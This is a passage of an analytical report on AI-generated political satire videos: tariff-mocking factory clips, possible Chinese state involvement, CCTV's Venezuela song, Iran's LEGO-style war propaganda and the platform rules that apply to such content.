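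OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a later operation whose operators requested cartoons criticising American tariffs. One operator called the accounts a "water army". The operators wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese, often using terms typical of China's public security system, and specified that the cartoons should show only Trump, not China or Xi Jinping. At least one factory clip would have broken that rule, since it showed Trump and his allies cleaning toilets under Xi's portrait. The instructions suggest that people working in the Chinese state's interest can be wary of putting Xi in a joke, though one group's instructions don't establish a policy for the whole state.

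None of these OpenAI case studies includes a factory clip, but this is weak evidence of independence because OpenAI mainly sees the use of its own products, and the makers may well have used Kling or something similar. The covert posts reached few people, but investigators may be catching mainly the clumsier campaigns, so a viral video could still be state-aided. DFRLab's *AI, memes, and hashtags* (2026) found that fake accounts also spread AI media in a later dispute over Venezuela. Still, the factory clips have few of the signs that exposed the other campaigns. Present evidence suggests that an independent maker most likely produced them, and that willing sharers and tolerant censors helped them spread.

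### What evidence would settle the matter

TikTok could answer much of the question from its records, which should show when and where someone registered axiang67, which devices logged in, and whether those devices ran other accounts. A link to dozens of accounts posting similar political material would be strong evidence that the account was not run by a lone amateur. The company behind the video generator could match the clip to a customer and a payment.

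X's data from 7 to 9 April, before the press took up the story, would show whether the early reposts came from established users or from new accounts acting together. An outside researcher could check some of this if the posts still exist. A copy on Douyin dated before 7 April would shift the search for the source to a different account. A leaked instruction to promote the clips would show that Chinese authorities actively supported them rather than just allowing them.

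The simplest step would be for a journalist to find Ben Lau and ask for the project files, including the separate shots, failed attempts and prompts. These would establish who made the video, but they would not rule out a sponsor, because a real person with a real account can still take money from a propaganda office. An investigator would need payment records or messages to check for sponsorship.

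## AI political video after the factory clips, May 2025 to December 2026

Several of the factory clips mocked Donald Trump, who often posts AI imagery himself. Tuquero (2025), in *The AI president*, counted 36 posts with AI material on Trump's Truth Social account in the first nine months of his second term. Twenty-one flattered Trump or his administration, 12 degraded his opponents and three promoted a policy message. The most widely shared was a fake video from September 2025 that put a sombrero and a handlebar moustache on Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats.

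Trump had adopted this style before the factory clips appeared. Early in 2025 he posted an AI video of Gaza as a beach resort, with his name in gold on the buildings. On a Sunday in July 2026 he posted over 40 AI pictures in a few hours, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 'insane' AI image posting spree alarms onlookers* (2026). On 3 December he reposted a parody of the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which an AI-generated Ronald Reagan shows him an America where Joe Biden is still president (James, *Trump Questions Becoming President in AI Video*, 2026).

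In August 2025 the US Department of Labor posted an AI-generated image that was almost the reverse of a factory clip. It was a poster, made to look old and slightly tattered, of a strong white workman, and the post linked to the government's apprenticeship programme. Index on Censorship's *Memes* (2025) compares the poster to Soviet and Nazi propaganda. A year later, PBS News' *With AI memes, Trump promotes mythical version of himself* (2026) contrasted the president's online fantasies with his struggle to restore manufacturing through tariffs.

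These posts are mostly aimed at Americans, so they provide little evidence about whether cheap AI video can reach or persuade people in another country. China and Iran both tried this in 2026, with very different results.

### CCTV's song about Venezuela

In January 2026, after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published an AI-generated parody of a popular meme song. Its English lyrics derided American interventions in Iraq, Syria and Venezuela. DFRLab, which investigates online influence campaigns, saw the parody as an attempt to reach an international audience in the style that Trump favours.

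The song received over 2.1 million likes on Douyin, whose audience is Chinese. Fake accounts promoted it on X, but DFRLab found "barely any organic traction" there, meaning few real users took it up. The song fell short of the factory clip, which drew millions of views on X, but the exact gap is unknown because DFRLab gives no view count for the song on X.

One possible reason is that a song from CCTV looks like propaganda, whereas the factory clip came from an unknown TikTok user. But official accounts can succeed with jokes. During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, Iranian embassies mocked Trump under their own names, and their posts spread widely in English, according to NUS Middle East Institute's *Iran’s Plastic Propaganda Coup*. One post showed a blank-faced dog as "those who were waiting last night for Iranian civilisation to be destroyed".

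Timing is a weaker explanation. The factory clip appeared between two tariff increases, and the song came out within about a week of Maduro's capture, so both were about the main news at the time.

The jokes differ more. The factory clip makes sense within seconds, even with the sound off, and an American could laugh at it without agreeing with China about anything. Listeners have to follow the song's words and accept its criticism of American foreign policy. Americans were also already arguing about whether they wanted factory jobs, so they could share the clip to take a side. CCTV's subject could have appealed to some Americans in the same way, because many of them dislike foreign wars too.

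The people who spread the videos may have mattered as much as the videos themselves. Real users with large enough followings to have an audience reposted the factory clip on X, while CCTV's song depended on fake accounts, which usually have few genuine followers. But real users may have ignored the song because they didn't find it funny. Two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. The comparison is also unfair to CCTV, since journalists wrote about the factory clip only because it had succeeded. Many other AI jokes about the tariffs must have attracted little attention.

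### An experiment on American views of China

A video that millions of people watch may leave their opinions unchanged or turn them against its maker. In *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) tested this for Chinese messaging by building a copy of the TikTok app and asking about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes each.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One saw real TikTok videos from Chinese state media and official accounts, including CGTN and the Chinese embassy in Washington. Another saw videos by influencers who present China favourably, and the third saw only non-political videos. One in five participants had to watch their whole feed. The rest could skip videos, as on the real app, and their feeds mixed the videos about China with ordinary entertainment. Afterwards, everyone rated China on a 4-point scale. The table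 shows how much average ratings differed from those of people who saw only non-political videos.

| Videos about China | Had to watch everything | Could skip |
|---|---|---|
| From influencers | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| From state media | −0.09 (possibly chance) | −0.09 |

These are small shifts. The largest, 0.21, is 7% of the scale's range, and the researchers don't know how long it lasts. The result for state media is still striking because they had predicted that it would improve opinions of China. An earlier experiment in 19 countries, by a team that included two of them, had found that it did. Although the state media and influencer videos had opposite effects, they held attention about equally well. Participants who could skip watched on average 27% of each state media video and 28% of each influencer video.

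One of the state media videos showed the Chinese foreign ministry's response to Trump's tariffs. People who received it rated China about 0.25 points lower, the third-largest drop for any video in the state media group. Incerti and colleagues warn that this figure does not isolate the video's effect, because each person saw several videos and the others could also affect the rating. The largest drop was among people who received a clip of a Chinese policeman trying to control monkeys on a country road, and it is hard to explain as a reaction to the clip's message.

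The experiment did not test AI satire. It had no separate group for such videos, and none of the 30 videos the paper describes appears to be AI satire. The closest is an influencer's live, on-camera impression of Trump in a Chinese Starbucks, which was associated with a rise of 0.27. The main question was also about China, whereas the factory clips attack an American policy, so a viewer could come away thinking less of the tariffs but no better of China. The results are a reason to doubt that official scolding wins over Americans, but they do not show whether the factory clips did.

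### Iran's LEGO-style videos

Iran's videos reached a much larger foreign audience than CCTV's song. The best-known maker, a Tehran-based outlet called Explosive Media, began in June 2025 with short Farsi videos with human presenters, which few people watched. On 7 March 2026, a week into the war, it switched to English-language AI cartoons with LEGO-like characters. *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos* (McNeil, 2026) describes one in which an Iranian commander raps while Trump falls into a bullseye made of the "Epstein files", the US government's records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

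LEGO propaganda existed before AI video. In 2020, China released a LEGO film mocking America's response to Covid, according to 404 Media (2026), which argued that Iran's campaign was new in its speed and scale. An Explosive Media representative told the BBC that the team had fewer than ten people. The BBC also reported, in an article republished by MyJoyOnline, that the team released one video about the ceasefire before any official announcement.

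The most detailed audience estimate comes from *Explosive Media*, a study by RRM Canada, a Canadian government unit that monitors foreign influence campaigns. It puts the total for March 2026 at 83 million or more, which it calls "users" in some places and "views" in others. Views is the safer reading, because one person can watch many clips. The total is more than twice Indicator's for 21 factory clips, and TikTok accounted for the largest share. RRM Canada also thinks that 200 million people probably saw at least one video, allowing for clips that platforms removed, but it does not explain how it reached that number.

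A larger figure, a billion views, comes from ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), a study of two coordinated networks on X with roughly 20 accounts each. The total covers everything they posted in a month, including false news and fabricated war footage, and LEGO-style clips were only a small part of it. RRM Canada cites ISD's experts for a billion views of "Iran's broader AI-driven operations". In the study, however, ISD was more cautious about state involvement. It found that Iranian and Russian diplomats had shared some posts, but had no further evidence of state backing and could not tell whether the operators wanted money or political influence.

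Russia's RT and Iranian state media shared Explosive Media's first LEGO-style video on X within 12 hours, but accounts in Iran or Russia drew only about 4% of the views RRM Canada counted over the whole month. Coverage by the BBC, CNN and The New York Times also helped the videos spread, and the British channel GB News reposted one on TikTok to a large audience. As with the factory clips, people and organisations outside the country did most of the sharing.

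The evidence of a state link is much stronger for Explosive Media's videos than for the factory clips. Explosive Media first called itself "totally independent", then admitted to the BBC that the Iranian government was a "customer". RRM Canada identified a man who appeared in more than 20 of Explosive Media's Farsi videos as a probable member of the 2024 presidential campaign team of Saeed Jalili, a senior security official. Jalili's Telegram account had directed followers to the man's work at Explosive Media. Part of the evidence rests on a facial resemblance.

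IBTimes UK's *AI Pro-Trump Propaganda Is Generating Billions of Impressions* names the Revayat-e Fath Institute, a media body linked to the Iranian state, as another maker of similar videos. In July the New York Post identified a nurse in Milwaukee as the author of viral LEGO-style clips glorifying Iran, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Автором иранских пропагандистских видео в стиле LEGO оказался медбрат из США* (2026). That report need not contradict RRM Canada's findings, which also include a growing number of imitators, but it makes a clip's style poor evidence of who made it.

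Explosive Media, a small outfit that looked independent, turned out to have a government client. This is also a reason for caution about the apparent independence of axiang67, the TikTok account that posted the first factory clip. Investigators could establish Explosive Media's government connection partly because it had published months of videos with a recognisable presenter. The axiang67 account is nearly empty and offers far fewer clues.

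Whether Iran's videos changed American opinion is unknown. McNeil reported that they had millions of views but found no clear sign of how much they influenced people. 404 Media argued that the Iranian clips addressed the concerns of ordinary Americans, while the White House's war memes, full of video game references, appealed only to Trump's supporters. It cited a Pew poll in which 61% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of the war. The poll cannot show that the videos worked, because rising petrol prices and the war itself also gave people reasons to disapprove. CSIS's *Tapping into America’s Distaste for Forever Wars* described the public Iran was addressing as "already divided over the conflict".

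The evidence that the videos spread a particular claim is stronger. In one clip, Explosive Media showed Iran capturing an American pilot, although US forces had rescued him, and its representative suggested that the real aim of the mission was to steal uranium. An American TikTok influencer then praised the LEGO videos as "shockingly accurate" and repeated the uranium story to her followers. The BBC does not report how many of them believed it.

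In June, China's state-run Global Times relayed criticism that the White House's AI videos made light of the war and its victims (*GT investigates*, 2026). Five months earlier, the state broadcaster CCTV had published its own comic song about American military interventions.

### Which rules apply to a factory clip

TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI-generated videos, and it can add a label itself when a file's metadata identifies an AI tool. The axiang67 post did not mention AI, so TikTok had grounds to add a label or ask for one. Viewers already knew the video was AI-generated, however, and a label would not have shown who made it or whether anyone had paid for it.

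TikTok has a stricter policy on public figures, which bans AI videos that bully them or falsely show them endorsing something. The policy does not cover the original factory clip, which contains only imaginary workers. The versions with Trump, Vance and Musk come closer to breaking it. Making shoes is not an endorsement, but a moderator might consider it degrading to show the president cleaning toilets under Xi Jinping's portrait. Moderators would also have to take into account that people have always ridiculed politicians.

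China's labelling rules came into force on 1 September 2025, almost five months after the clips appeared. They require AI-generated video to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Users must declare AI-generated material when they upload it, and platforms must check the metadata and warn viewers. The rules cover services in mainland China, so they would now apply to a factory clip on Douyin or Weibo but not to the same clip on TikTok or X. A labelled clip could still mock Americans as before, since the label only discloses the use of AI.

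The major platforms also ban coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and the fake accounts that Graphika found are a clear example of it. No one has published evidence that axiang67 belonged to such a network. If a propaganda office secretly paid the account's owner, that would violate TikTok's separate ban on paid political content, but TikTok would have difficulty detecting a payment made outside the app.

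Platforms can apply rules on state media only when they know that an outlet belongs to a state. TikTok labels such accounts, and in 2024 it announced that it would stop recommending those that target foreign audiences with current affairs. It could therefore restrict an official CGTN video but not an identical one from a private user. X dropped its state media labels in 2023.

Fabricated war footage is easier to write a rule against than cartoons are, because it can make people believe in an attack that never happened. X introduced a policy of suspending accounts that post unlabelled AI videos of armed conflict, or cutting off their earnings. ISD still found unlabelled fake videos of captured American soldiers and downed jets that had millions of views. Nobody mistakes a LEGO figure in a fighter jet for real footage, but a cartoon can contain false claims, as the one about the pilot did.

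Platforms acted against the Iranian cartoons. RTÉ reported that YouTube suspended Explosive Media's account in April 2026, and RRM Canada found that platforms often removed the videos for breaking their terms of service, without specifying which terms. New accounts appeared almost as quickly. Platforms therefore sometimes remove even open satire, especially when its maker works for a government at war.

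The factory clips are harder to regulate because they used obviously invented scenes to ridicule a policy, and rules against deception mostly don't cover ridicule. A rule broad enough to ban the clips would also cover much of what Americans post about their own politicians, including Trump's video of Jeffries in a sombrero. Trump's allies defend such posts as jokes. Tuquero reported that after Trump posted an AI video of himself dumping faeces on protesters, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters the president was "using satire to make a point".
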